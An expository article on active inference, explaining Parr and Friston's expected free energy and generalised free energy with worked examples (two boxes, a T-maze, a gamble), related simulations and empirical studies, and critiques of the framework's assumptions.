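# Thomas Parr on expected free energy, epistemic value and generalised free energy

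## Active inference and the problem of observations not yet made

Active inference is a theory of the brain, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which perception and action both improve the fit between an agent's internal model and its sensory data. When predictions and data disagree, the agent can revise its beliefs or act to obtain different data. Thomas Parr is a neurologist and theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Oxford. He applies theoretical neurobiology to the symptoms of neurological disease, according to the university's graduate school for clinical academics (OUCAGS, 2025). Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston wrote *Active Inference* (2022), the first comprehensive textbook on the theory.

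When we read, Parr points out in *Your brain does not perceive reality, it predicts it*, our eye movements select the data that best resolve uncertainty about what comes next. To choose where to look, a reader therefore has to weigh up words not yet seen. This causes a technical difficulty because variational free energy, the quantity an active inference agent minimises, depends on observations already made. The usual solution was to score each plan with a separate quantity, expected free energy. *Generalised free energy and active inference* (Parr and Friston, 2019) compares that solution with a single objective, generalised free energy, which covers past and future together.

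### The generative model

Both objectives need a generative model, which is the agent's probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world produce its observations. A hidden state is a feature of the world that the agent must infer. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a heat source, whose temperature the agent must infer from the warmth it feels.

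Parr and Friston work with discrete states and discrete time steps. At each step τ the world is in some state s_τ and yields an outcome o_τ. The next state depends on the present one and on what the agent does. A policy, written π, is a fixed sequence of actions, such as "left, then left again". (In reinforcement learning the same word usually means a rule that assigns an action to each situation.)

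Suppose an agent faces two closed boxes, one of which holds food. It can open the left box, open the right box, or wait. Its model has five parts.

| Part | What it specifies | In the toy case |
|---|---|---|
| A, likelihood | Probability of each outcome in each state | An open box shows food if the food is in it, and otherwise looks empty |
| B, transitions | Probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | Opening a box changes which box is open; the food stays put |
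| C, preferences | Probability of each outcome, set high for outcomes the agent wants | Food 0.6, empty box 0.2, closed lids 0.2 |
| D, initial states | Probability of each state at the first step | Both boxes closed, food equally likely to be left or right |
| E, fixed policy prior | Probability of each policy before other considerations, like a habit | One third each |

Such a model generates data by drawing a state from D, then an outcome from that state's column in A, then a new state from the B matrix for the chosen action, and so on. The model describes the agent's environment, not the agent, and can be far simpler than the real environment.

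C differs from the other terms because it expresses wants as probabilities. Da Costa and colleagues describe a preference as "simply something an agent (believes it) is likely to work towards". In the formulation that Parr and Friston start from, C is not a factor of the model alongside A and B, and it affects the agent only by making some policies more probable than others. *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2025), an independent tutorial, makes the separation explicit by giving preferences a different symbol from the generative model.

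### Surprise, entropy and divergence

Four quantities from information theory recur throughout.

The surprise of an observation o is its negative log probability under the model, −ln P(o), which is unrelated to the emotion of surprise. An observation with probability 1 has a surprise of zero, and one with probability 1/2 has a surprise of ln 2, about 0.69.

Entropy is average surprise, and so measures how uncertain a distribution is:

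H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x)

The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence measures how far one distribution, Q, departs from another, P:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x) / P(x)]

It is never negative, it equals zero only when the two distributions match, and it generally changes if Q and P swap places.

Mutual information is how much knowing one variable is expected to reduce uncertainty about another. For outcomes and states it is itself a KL divergence, between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were unrelated:

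I(o; s) = KL(Q(o, s) ‖ Q(o)Q(s)) = H(s) − expected H(s given o)

In the toy case, opening either box gives an outcome that shares ln 2 nats of information with the food's location, because the agent starts with two equally likely possibilities and ends with one. The outcome of waiting shares no information with it.

Parr and Friston explain why an organism would minimise surprise by starting from the fact that living things persist, which means that they keep to a small share of the states open to them. A human body, for example, stays near 37 °C. For a system that has settled into such a regime, surprise averaged over time equals entropy, so keeping surprise low keeps the system within its range. They concede that this sounds bold, but reply that every constraint on behaviour can go into the generative model as a prior belief, after which all of them count towards the same quantity to be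 minimised. That makes the framework very flexible, and much then depends on which priors the modeller chooses. Parr acknowledges that critics call the wider principle unfalsifiable.

### Variational free energy

Surprise is often impossible to compute directly, because P(o) is a sum over every combination of hidden states and policies that could have produced the data. Variational free energy replaces it with something the agent can evaluate. Let Q(s, π) be the agent's current beliefs about states and policies, with o and s standing for whole sequences. Then

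F = E_Q[ln Q(s, π) − ln P(o, s, π)]

where E_Q means the average under Q. Da Costa and colleagues show the link to surprise by starting from the KL divergence between the agent's beliefs and the exact Bayesian answer, P(s, π | o). Expanding that divergence and rearranging gives

F = −ln P(o) + KL(Q(s, π) ‖ P(s, π | o))

The last term cannot be negative, so F is never smaller than surprise. Lowering F by adjusting Q moves the beliefs towards the correct posterior, and F equals surprise exactly when they match it. The agent usually cannot tell how close its beliefs are, because measuring the distance would require the posterior, which it cannot compute.

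The same quantity splits another way:

F = KL(Q(s, π) ‖ P(s, π)) − E_Q[ln P(o | s, π)]

The KL divergence here is complexity, or how far the agent's beliefs have moved from its priors. The average log probability subtracted from it is accuracy, or how well those beliefs explain the data. Free energy is low when the beliefs explain the data well and stay close to the priors.

When the agent opens the left box and sees food, its free energy depends on how it updates its belief. If it becomes certain that the food was on the left, complexity is ln 2 and accuracy is zero, its maximum. Free energy is then ln 2, which is also the surprise of an outcome with probability one half. If the agent had kept its even odds, complexity would have been zero, but free energy would have been infinite because the agent would still have assigned probability one half to a state that could not have produced what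 it saw.

### What the future contributes

All of this uses observations the agent has already made. A planning agent also has beliefs about future states, and Parr and Friston examine what happens to free energy when the sum includes future time steps.

They first simplify Q by treating the state at each time step as independent of the others, given the policy. This is a mean-field approximation, a standard device for making such calculations manageable. Free energy then becomes an average over policies plus a cost for departing from the policy prior:

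F = E_Q(π)[F_π] + KL(Q(π) ‖ P(π))

F_π is the free energy of one policy, and is itself a sum over time steps. If t is the present, each step contributes

F_πτ = −E_Q[1(τ ≤ t) · ln P(o_τ | s_τ) + ln P(s_τ | s_τ−1, π) − ln Q(s_τ | π)]

The factor 1(τ ≤ t) equals one for the past and present and zero for the future, so the term containing the likelihood A drops out of every future step. That term requires actual outcomes, which do not exist yet for those steps. States remain because they enter the formula as beliefs, and an agent can have beliefs about the future.

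For future steps only a complexity cost remains, namely the divergence between the agent's beliefs about coming states and what the transition probabilities predict. Neither A nor C appears in it. Minimising F with respect to beliefs about policies gives

Q(π) = σ(ln P(π) − F_π)

where σ, the softmax function, exponentiates its inputs and rescales them to sum to one. Before any data arrive, F_π contains nothing but complexity, and the agent's beliefs about policies therefore take no account of what those policies would reveal or achieve.

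In the toy case, exact inference makes beliefs about future states match the model's predictions, so complexity is zero for all three policies. The agent therefore assigns each policy the one third it had from E, and has no preference for looking for the food over sitting in front of closed lids.

Parr and Friston call this result unsatisfying. The agent knows that outcomes are coming, yet its model does not include them. Each new observation also adds a variable to the model, so the agent computes its beliefs under a different model at each step. Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025), in *Five Fristonian Formulae*, still argue that a second quantity is needed because free energy is a function of observations and cannot be used to choose between futures that nobody has observed.

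### The reductio and expected free energy

If free energy does not provide sensible beliefs about policies, the policy prior must. Parr and Friston argue for one such prior by *reductio ad absurdum*. In active inference, an agent infers which policy it is pursuing and acts accordingly. If a creature minimised free energy but had no prior belief that it would select policies that do so, it would infer, and so pursue, policies that fail to minimise free energy. This contradicts the assumption that it minimises free energy, so the creature must expect to choose the policies with the lowest expected free energy.

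Earlier papers reach the same conclusion with shorter arguments. Friston, Rosch and colleagues (2017), in *Deep temporal models and active inference*, observe that beliefs cannot change outcomes, so only action can reduce surprise. Kaplan and Friston (2018), in *Planning and navigation as active inference*, argue that expected surprise is entropy, so an agent trying to avoid surprise should choose policies that resolve uncertainty. The reductio shows that the agent needs some belief about its own future conduct. Critics dispute whether it also picks out one formula for "the free energy expected in the future".

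The formula Parr and Friston use goes back to Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015), in *Active inference and epistemic value*, who treated choice as the minimisation of expected free energy. For a policy π it is a sum over future steps, G_π = Σ G_πτ, with

G_πτ = −E[ln P(o_τ, s_τ) − ln Q(s_τ | π)]

This looks much like variational free energy. The main difference is that the average is now over outcomes as well as states. The agent predicts what it would observe by passing its beliefs about a future state through the likelihood A, which gives P(o_τ | s_τ)Q(s_τ | π). Preferences enter through the joint probability P(o_τ, s_τ) = P(s_τ | o_τ)P(o_τ), where P(o_τ) is C.

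If the agent with two boxes opens the left one, it expects to see food half the time. It would know where the food is after either outcome, so P(s | o) is one.

- Seeing food contributes ln 1 + ln 0.6 − ln 0.5, or 0.18.
- Seeing an empty box contributes ln 1 + ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or −0.92.

The average is −0.37, and the minus sign in front makes G equal to 0.37. Opening the right box gives the same score. Waiting is certain to yield closed lids and doesn't change the odds on the food's location, so the terms for the state cancel and G is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Lower is better, and opening a box scores lower partly because it may yield food and partly because it reveals where the food is.

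The scores then enter the prior over policies:

Q_0(π) = σ(ln P(π) − G_π)

The agent's even thirds become 0.437 for each box and 0.126 for waiting. Once observations come in, the evidence they provide about each policy joins the sum:

Q(π) = σ(ln P(π) − G_π − F_π)

Parr and Friston write the adjusted prior as Q_0(π) because it depends, through G, on the agent's current beliefs about states, whereas P(π) is the fixed prior that E specifies. van Oostrum and colleagues note that one could object to calling Q_0(π) a prior, since it changes with the observations. They also find that the F_π term affects the choice of the next action only where habit ties later actions to earlier ones. For example, if an agent almost always goes left twice or right twice, evidence that it went left the first time bears on what it will do next.

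With G in the policy prior, the rest of the calculation can stay the same. Future outcomes remain outside the model until they happen, and G compensates for their absence. Generalised free energy instead includes them from the beginning as hidden variables, and the agent's beliefs about them become certainties as the observations arrive. Parr and Friston argue that this removes the need to give the agent a special prior belief that it will minimise free energy.

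## How expected free energy makes an agent seek information

The definition of expected free energy has no separate term for information, but rearranging the formula produces one. There are two main ways to rearrange it. The first describes an agent as seeking both knowledge and preferred outcomes, and the second describes it as avoiding unwanted outcomes and unclear evidence.

### Two forms of the same score

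Without its time index, the formula for one future step is

G = −E[ln P(o, s) − ln Q(s | π)]

As before, P(o, s) splits into P(s | o)P(o), which gives

G = −E[ln P(s | o) − ln Q(s | π)] − E[ln P(o)]

The first average is epistemic value. Q(s | π) is the agent's belief about the future state before the outcome arrives, and P(s | o) is its belief afterwards, so the average measures how far the agent expects the outcome to move its beliefs. With exact Bayesian updating, it equals the mutual information between outcomes and states. The remaining average, E[ln P(o)], is extrinsic value, the expected log probability of the outcomes under the preferences C. G is therefore minus the sum of these two values. For the agent with two closed boxes, opening one has an epistemic value of 0.69 and an extrinsic value of −1.06, so its G is 0.37.

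Bayes' rule leads to the other form. It states that

P(s | o) / Q(s | π) = P(o | s) / Q(o | π)

where Q(o | π) is the predicted probability of the outcome. Replacing the left-hand ratio with the right-hand one and regrouping gives

G = E[ln Q(o | π) − ln P(o)] − E[ln P(o | s)]

The first average is now risk, the KL divergence of predicted outcomes from preferred ones. The rest is ambiguity, the average entropy of outcomes once the state is known. So G is also risk plus ambiguity. This step treats P(s | o) as the exact posterior under the policy, which approximate inference does not guarantee.

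The two forms differ in where they put the entropy of the predicted outcomes, H(o):

- Epistemic value = H(o) − ambiguity
- Risk = −H(o) − extrinsic value

A policy can therefore have lower risk than another even though it is less likely to produce the best outcome. In the box example, the agent's preferences are 0.6 for food and 0.2 for each of the other two outcomes. A policy that guaranteed food would have a risk of −ln 0.6, or 0.51. A policy that produced the three outcomes in the preferred proportions would have a risk of zero. If the hidden state also fully determined the outcome, G would be zero too, and the agent would choose this policy over guaranteed food.

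Parr and Friston link the epistemic term to an older idea of the brain as a scientist, whose actions are experiments that test hypotheses about the world. For the extrinsic term they borrow the image of a "crooked scientist", who designs experiments to confirm prior beliefs, which here are the agent's preferences. An agent that expects to eat, and so goes where food is likely, collects data that confirm its expectation. Under expected free energy, the preferences C bias only the choice of experiment and have no direct effect on how the agent interprets the results.

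If the agent finds all outcomes equally desirable, extrinsic value is the same for every policy, so the agent chooses between policies only by how much information it expects to gain. If it already knows which state each policy will bring about, epistemic value is zero and it chooses based on its preferences alone.

### A worked example in a T-maze

Parr and Friston's test case is a T-maze with four locations. A simulated rat starts in the centre. A context that the rat can't see determines which arm, left or right, yields the reward 90% of the time. Once the rat enters an arm, it can't leave. At the fourth location, a blue or green cue reveals the context. The rat also sees blue or green in the centre, but there the colour is random. The rat prefers the reward to either colour, and either colour to finding nothing.

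The calculation below is an illustration with round numbers, not a result from the paper. It looks one step ahead and assumes that the wrong arm yields the reward 10% of the time. The log preferences are +2 for the reward, 0 for each colour and −2 for no reward. To turn these into log probabilities, we subtract the log of the sum of their exponentials:

ln(e² + 1 + 1 + e⁻²) = 2.254

At the start the rat gives each context a probability of one half. It therefore considers blue and green equally likely at the centre and at the cue, and reward and no reward equally likely in either arm. The average log preference is zero at every location, so extrinsic value is −2.254 at all of them. The locations differ only in the information they provide, and the centre provides none. The cue reveals the context, which is worth ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). An arm gives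 good but imperfect evidence, worth 0.368 nats on average. For example, finding the reward on the left raises the probability of the left context from 50% to 90%.

| Location | Epistemic value | Extrinsic value | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | −2.254 | 1.561 | 0.693 | 2.254 |
| Cue | 0.693 | −2.254 | 1.561 | 0 | 1.561 |
| Either arm | 0.368 | −2.254 | 1.561 | 0.325 | 1.886 |

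Risk is the same for every option, so the options differ only in ambiguity, and the cue has the least. If the agent has no habits, the softmax gives the cue a probability of 34%, each arm 25% and the centre 17%. An agent that acts on its most probable policy goes to the cue, as the agents in Parr and Friston's simulations do.

Suppose the cue shows that the reward is on the right. The rat can learn nothing more at the cue location, so that location's G rises to 2.254. The right arm has an expected log preference of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6, which gives a lower G of 0.654, so the rat goes there. The rat switches from exploring to exploiting without an extra rule, because epistemic value disappears once the rat is certain.

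However, the rat's first choice depends on its preferences. It chooses an arm over the cue when the average of the two log preferences for reward and no reward exceeds 0.325, the gap in epistemic value. With +4 for reward and −2 for no reward, the average is 1, so G is 2.670 for an arm and 3.345 for the cue, and the rat goes straight to an arm. If the preferences are symmetric, the rat visits the cue first even when they are strong, because the average is still zero at +6 and −6. If they are asymmetric, strength matters. The rat visits the cue first at +1 and −0.5, but goes straight to an arm when both numbers are doubled.

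A planner that cared only about reward would also visit the cue first if it could plan to choose its next move based on what the cue showed, so the visit alone does not prove curiosity for its own sake. Parr and Friston's policies are fixed sequences of actions, which cannot branch in this way. Going to the cue and then left has no more expected reward than going left at once, so the agent needs the epistemic term to give it a reason to visit the cue.

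### Salience and novelty

The rat in this example knows how the maze works and is unsure only which context it is in. A real animal may also not know how often an arm contains a reward. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) separates these two kinds of uncertainty. Salience is the information a policy is expected to give about hidden states, and novelty is the information it is expected to give about the model's parameters, such as the probabilities in A. In the paper's example, not knowing whether your tea has milk in it is uncertainty about a state, while not knowing what milky tea tastes like is uncertainty about a parameter.

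If the agent treats A as something to infer, epistemic value has two parts:

G = −novelty − salience − extrinsic value

Novelty depends on how much experience the agent already has. The agent stores what it has learned about A as counts of how often each outcome has followed each state. For an option that either wins or loses, one more try is expected to provide 0.193 nats of information about the chance of winning if the counts are one win and one loss, but only about 0.005 nats if they are fifty wins and fifty losses. The estimated chance of winning is one half in both cases, but the agent has much less left to learn in the second.

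The two parts can therefore favour opposite choices. Salience favours places where each outcome clearly identifies one state, while novelty favours options whose outcomes the agent cannot yet predict but could learn to predict better by trying them.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues show the effect of novelty in a simulated maze with a safe arm and a risky one. The log preferences are 2 for the small safe reward, 4 for the large risky reward and −2 for no reward. The agent knows what the safe arm holds, but not how often the risky arm gives a reward. In a run of 32 trials where the true chance of the risky reward was 50%, the agent tried the risky arm repeatedly at first, then settled on the safe one after the tenth trial. The safe arm is the better choice on preferences alone, because the log preference for its outcome is 2, while the average for the risky arm is 1. When the true chance was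 75%, the risky arm's average was 2.5 and the agent kept choosing it.

They then removed the novelty term. Without it, an agent that chose precisely never discovered that the 75% arm was better, and one that chose more randomly discovered it slowly, by chance. Across 1,000 simulated experiments at 50%, the agent with the novelty term strongly favoured the risky arm in early trials and then stopped favouring it, while the more random agent showed no early preference.

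A version of the task with a cue demonstrates salience. The risky arm paid out 75% or 25% of the time, depending on a hidden context. This context changed at random between trials, so learning the arm's average payout would not have helped the agent. The agent checked the cue on every trial before choosing.

These results are all simulated, with no human or animal data. They distinguish directed from random exploration, but not expected free energy from other theories of directed exploration. For example, the standard upper confidence bound rule, which adds a bonus to uncertain options, would also favour the risky arm early and stop favouring it later.

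### Evidence from human choices

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested people on a similar task in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*. Twenty-five participants with an average age of about 21 played 120 trials of an apple-collecting game while the researchers recorded their brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG). A safe path always gave 6 apples. A risky path gave between 0 and 12, with an average of 9.6 in a good context and 2.4 in a bad one. The context changed at random from trial to trial, and on some trials participants could give a ranger one apple to learn the context.

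Participants usually paid. When they knew the context was good, they almost always took the risky path. When they knew it was bad, they tried the risky path at first and then mostly chose the safe one. When they did not know the context, they split about evenly between the two.

The researchers fitted three models to each person's choices: active inference and two basic forms of reinforcement learning, one with a model of the task and one without. Active inference had the best score on the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters.

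This is weaker support for expected free energy than it may seem, for three reasons. First, the rival models had no bonus for information, so the comparison does not show whether expected free energy explains exploration better than an upper confidence bound or a similar rule. Second, the active inference model had separate adjustable weights for novelty, salience and extrinsic value in each participant, whereas the theory's formula adds the three without weights. Third, paying the ranger was profitable, so someone who understood the game and wanted only apples would have paid too. A player who knows the context can get 9.6 apples in good contexts and 6 in bad ones. That averages 7.8, or 6.8 after the fee, compared with 6 without asking.

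In the EEG data, expected free energy correlated with estimated activity in the frontal pole when participants decided whether to pay, and in the rostral middle frontal gyrus, another frontal region, when they chose a path. The value of learning about the context correlated with activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, and the value of learning the payout odds with activity in the rostral middle frontal gyrus. These results survived correction for multiple comparisons, but many others did not, and the amount of novelty itself did not correlate significantly with activity after correction. Extrinsic value, which is one component of expected free energy, also correlated with activity in the rostral middle frontal gyrus, so a correlation there is not good evidence that the brain computes the combined score. The researchers located the activity using an average head model instead of a scan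 of each participant, which makes the locations less precise.

### Choosing which data to collect

Scientists face the same problem as the rat when they decide which measurement to make next. In *Active Data Selection and Information Seeking*, Parr, Friston and Zeidman (2024) apply the same mathematics to this decision. The expected information gain from a measurement is the entropy of the predicted data minus the average entropy that would remain if the parameters were known. This is epistemic value with parameters in place of states. Statisticians have used expected information gain to design experiments since the 1950s.

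In one toy example, a program estimates an unknown curve from noisy measurements and can choose where to take them. When 28 points were chosen at random, several were almost in the same place and added little information. When the program chose points by information gain, it spread them out and did not return to an earlier location until late in the run. The researchers then added an option to stop, with a small preference for taking it. The program stopped after 15 measurements, when the information it expected from another one no longer outweighed that preference. The formula that weighs information gain against preferences in this way is an expected free energy.

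A simpler rule, measuring wherever the prediction is least certain, works only when noise is the same everywhere. If some places were noisier, the program would keep measuring there, because more measurements never remove the uncertainty due to noise. Information gain avoids this by subtracting that uncertainty. In a version where noise increased with distance from the centre, the program started in the middle, worked outwards and stopped when there was little left to learn.

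The most practical example is a simulated clinical trial that enrols patients in groups of eight. Before each group starts, the program chooses when to check survival and whether to treat a third, half or two thirds of the patients. The simulated treatment is harmful. When the program chose by information gain, it moved the checks later, because a patient who is alive at a late check was also alive at every earlier time. Its estimates of survival improved slightly. When the researchers added a preference for long-term survival, the program assigned more patients to the placebo as evidence of harm built up.

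Parr and colleagues present these as demonstrations and do not systematically measure the benefits. They also point out that choosing the preferences for a real trial would be an ethical decision, because the preferences determine how much harm to patients is acceptable in exchange for knowledge.

### Information about the rules themselves

In the more recent *Five Fristonian Formulae*, Parr and colleagues still describe expected free energy as a balance between seeking information and seeking value. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, December 2025), which Parr co-wrote, adds a third kind of information to salience and novelty: information about which of several competing models is correct.

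The test is a puzzle with three coloured balls. The agent can look at only one ball at a time and has to work out which colour to choose. The colour of the centre ball determines which ball gives the answer: the left one if the centre is red, the centre one if it is green and the right one if it is blue. The agent starts with 81 candidate rules and commits to one when the evidence for it is overwhelming.

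With all three kinds of information gain, the agent needed 19.4 trials on average to find the rule. Without the gain over models and parameters, it needed 28.5, and its average score, correct answers minus incorrect ones, fell from 150 to 89.2. With no information gain, the score fell to 51 and the agent failed to find the rule within 64 trials in about half of the games. In one of 64 games, however, the agent with all three kinds committed to a wrong rule after six trials.

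These comparisons show that each kind of information gain helps within this design. They do not test how expected free energy balances information against reward, because the agent had no preference between right and wrong answers until it had settled on a rule.

Friston and colleagues also argue that "one cannot learn to be curious". The value of a piece of information depends on the agent's current beliefs, which change as it learns, so no fixed rule linking observations to actions can capture it. This argument works against agents that respond only to their current observation, but it is less convincing against a learner with memory, which could base its choices on everything it has seen and might learn from experience when looking is useful.

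## How generalised free energy treats the future

In generalised free energy, Parr and Friston treat future outcomes as hidden variables, so the agent needs beliefs about outcomes as well as states.

### Building the objective

The agent's belief about the outcome at step τ under policy π is Q(o_τ | π). The agent gets it by passing its belief about the state through a distribution Q(o_τ | s_τ), which depends on whether the step has happened yet:

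- For a future step, it equals the likelihood A, so the agent predicts outcomes from the states it expects.
- For a past or present step, it puts all the probability on the outcome that the agent observed.

Each policy and time step then contributes

𝓕_πτ = −E_Q[ln P(o_τ, s_τ | s_τ−1, π) − ln Q(o_τ | π) − ln Q(s_τ | π)]

As with variational free energy, the total is an average over policies plus KL(Q(π) ‖ P(π)).

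The preferences C also move. Under expected free energy they affect only the prior over policies. Here they become part of the generative model, which multiplies the likelihood by the preferences and rescales the result:

P(o | s, m) = P(o | s) P(o | m) / Z

The letter m stands for the agent's model, and P(o | m) is C. The prior over policies is now just E, the fixed habit term. For past steps, Parr and Friston make C flat, so preferences do not affect what the agent concludes from data it already has.

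Past steps therefore contribute ordinary variational free energy, and future steps contribute a new quantity, 𝓖:

𝓕_π = Σ F_πτ (past and present) + Σ 𝓖_πτ (future)

𝓖 = complexity + risk + ambiguity

𝓖 = complexity − epistemic value − extrinsic value

Risk and ambiguity add up to G. If the agent believes exactly what its model predicts, complexity is zero and 𝓖 equals G.

Parr and Friston point out in an appendix to the paper's 2018 preprint that older rules for choosing data, such as maximising information gain, use only some of these parts.

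The decomposition is not exactly equal to the definition. The definition averages the log of the transition probabilities over beliefs about the previous state, while the decomposition's complexity term takes the log of their average. The two are equal if the agent is certain of the previous state. Otherwise the definition gives a higher value. For the agent with two boxes, that value is infinite, because treating time steps as independent gives some probability to the food switching boxes. The calculations below use the decomposition.

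### One objective, but different beliefs

Minimising generalised free energy with respect to beliefs about policies gives

Q(π) = σ(ln P(π) − 𝓕_π)

The older scheme gives σ(ln P(π) − G_π − F_π), which has the same form. F_π already includes the complexity of future steps, and adding this to the risk and ambiguity in G produces 𝓖. The schemes differ before the first observation, when the older prior over policies contains only G and the new one also includes complexity. Parr and Friston consider this difference negligible because the agent does not act until it has observed something.

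The larger difference is in the beliefs that go into these formulas. Under the new scheme, unlike the older one, wanting an outcome directly affects what the agent believes about future states.

Generalised free energy is meant to be a single objective, but Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) still see two in it. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, they describe methods based on generalised free energy that subtract a mutual information term only for the future part of the model. They look for a formulation that uses the same objective for every part.

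### The missing normaliser

When Parr and Friston substitute the model into the objective, they drop Z along with the constants. But Z is the sum of P(o | s)P(o | m) over outcomes, so it depends on the state and is high for states that tend to produce preferred outcomes. Keeping it would add the average of ln Z(s) to 𝓖. Parr and Friston do not work out what difference this makes, but the box example shows it.

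Suppose the agent knows that the food is on the left. Without Z, opening the left box scores −ln 0.6, or 0.51, and opening the right box scores −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The agent opens the left box because its score is lower. Keeping Z adds ln 0.6 to the first score and ln 0.2 to the second, so both become zero and the agent has no reason to prefer the box with the food.

This cancellation is exact when the state determines the outcome, but the result can be worse when it doesn't. For example, the rat in the previous section's T-maze has log preferences of +2 for the reward and −2 for no reward, and has learned that the reward is on the right. With Z included, the right arm scores 0.30 and staying at the cue scores zero. Lower scores are better, so the rat stays at the cue.

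Dropping Z therefore changes the agent's behaviour, because preferences guide it properly only when Z is gone. The paper's later formulas do fit a slightly different model, which multiplies all the factors together and divides by one overall constant. Omitting that constant changes nothing. In that model, however, C works like evidence that the agent has succeeded, where success is more probable after preferred outcomes, rather than as an ordinary prior over outcomes.

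*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) connects this kind of model to control as inference, a family of machine learning methods in which the agent assumes it will succeed and infers which actions would lead to that success. Gottwald and Braun find that in the version with Z, minimising ordinary variational free energy would return the fixed prior over actions, so the agent would not plan. In their view, minimising Parr and Friston's objective is not Bayesian inference.

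### How preferences change beliefs

Minimising generalised free energy with respect to beliefs about a future state gives, up to a constant,

ln Q(s_τ | π) = E[ln P(s_τ | s_τ−1, π)] + E[ln P(s_τ+1 | s_τ, π)] − H[P(o_τ | s_τ)] + E[ln P(o_τ) − ln Q(o_τ | π)]

The first two terms make the belief fit the states before and after it. The third lowers the probability the agent assigns to states whose outcomes are hard to predict. The last raises the probability of states whose outcomes are more probable under the preferences than under the agent's current predictions. Parr and Friston call its effect an optimistic distortion.

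When each state produces its own distinct outcome, the agent's belief in a state is proportional to the square root of the product of the state's predicted probability and the preference for its outcome. In the box example, an agent considering the left box gives food on the left a weight of √(0.5 × 0.6) and food on the right a weight of √(0.5 × 0.2), so it believes there is a 63% chance that the food is on the left. If it considers the right box instead, it believes there is a 63% chance that the food is on the right, even though its choice has no effect on where the food is.

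This barely changes what the agent does. Each box now scores 0.29 instead of 0.37, and the probability of opening each one rises from 0.437 to 0.441.

The optimism spreads backwards in time because each belief has to fit the next one. If the agent expects to be at its goal at step four, it becomes more confident that at step three it will be somewhere that leads to the goal, and so on back to the present. The effect usually weakens at earlier steps, since several routes may lead to the same place. Parr and Friston compare this to shopping for dinner, where we would have no reason to buy ingredients if we did not believe we would end up eating.

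The preprint's subtitle, "can the future cause the past?", refers to how the agent's present beliefs about a distant step affect its present beliefs about nearer steps, and through them its next action. No signal travels back in time. The preprint concludes that "the future can indeed cause the past". The published version drops the subtitle and adds "(beliefs about)" before "the future" in that conclusion, which is more accurate. It also drops a claim that active inference is just a statement of Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics.

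### The simulation

Parr and Friston compared the two schemes in the four-location T-maze described earlier. Their agents chose between ten policies and planned over four time steps.

Both agents went to the cue first. It was green, which meant the reward was on the right, and both then went to the right arm and found the reward.

The two agents' beliefs differed more than their behaviour. At the first step, both expected to visit the cue next. The agent using expected free energy believed it would then stay there, while the agent using generalised free energy optimistically, and correctly, believed it would end up in one of the arms. Their beliefs converged as the agents made observations.

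The backward effect was small. At the first step, the generalised agent gave slightly more probability than the other agent to being in an arm at step two, and slightly less to being at the cue. An agent cannot leave an arm, so if it expects to be in one at step four, it has reason to think it may already be there at step three, and perhaps at step two.

A simulation like this can show that an objective can produce a certain behaviour, but not that brains use that objective. Parr and Friston tested no people or animals. They link the distortion to earlier research on human optimism, but human optimism has many possible explanations. Choices in this maze could not show which objective brains use, because both agents make the same choices. An experiment would have to measure what an animal expects several steps ahead, or use a task where the two schemes lead to different choices.

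The comparison also lacks an agent without the epistemic term, so it does not show what that term contributes. Nuijten and colleagues tested agents with and without epistemic terms in a similar maze, using their own, related objective. In all 200 episodes, the agent with epistemic terms visited the cue and found the reward. Two agents without them never visited the cue and chose the correct arm about half the time.

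### Does the agent assume good luck?

Researchers in control as inference already knew that this kind of optimism can cause bad decisions. If an agent assumes that it will succeed and works out what must have happened, part of the answer may be that it got lucky. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the resulting value of an action, which in its simplest form is

value = reward + ln E[exp(future value)]

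A few very good outcomes dominate an average of exponentials, so the agent overvalues gambles. Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that the agent behaves as if it could influence chance events, with a penalty for departing from the true probabilities. This can be disastrous, because the agent assumes that unlikely but extremely bad outcomes won't happen.

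Parr and Friston answer that the complexity term penalises the agent for distorting its beliefs, which favours policies that lead naturally to preferred outcomes. They do not test this on a gamble, but one could do so with a simple calculation.

Suppose an agent can take a small prize for certain or gamble on a large one, with a 10% chance of winning it and a 90% chance of getting nothing. Its preferences make the large prize ten times as probable as the small one, and the small prize ten times as probable as nothing. On a log scale the small prize is halfway between the other two outcomes, so an agent that maximised its average log preference would gamble only if its chance of winning were at least 50%.

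With undistorted beliefs, the gamble scores 3.92 and the small prize 2.41, so the agent takes the small prize. But generalised free energy lets the agent adjust its beliefs to lower the score. It comes to believe it has a 77% chance of winning. This adds a complexity term of 1.26, but risk falls from 3.92 to 0.63. The gamble now scores 1.88, so the agent prefers it.

| Rule | Chance of winning needed to prefer the gamble |
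|---|---|
| Average log preference | 50% |
| Expected free energy | 36% |
| Inference that assumes success | 9% |
| Generalised free energy | 5% |

The complexity penalty limits the distortion but does not prevent it. The agent changes its beliefs only when this lowers the total score, so the change can only make a gamble look better, while a guaranteed prize gets no such benefit. Inference that assumes success already includes this penalty, as Levine describes. Under generalised free energy, the agent accepts even worse odds because it is also rewarded for the information it gains by finding out whether it won.

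The result also depends on how the modeller describes the gamble. Here winning and losing are different states, so the agent can be optimistic about which one it will reach. This optimism can't extend to what a state produces, because the agent's beliefs about future outcomes have to follow the likelihood A. If the gamble were a single state that produced the large prize 10% of the time, the agent would again need a 50% chance of winning.

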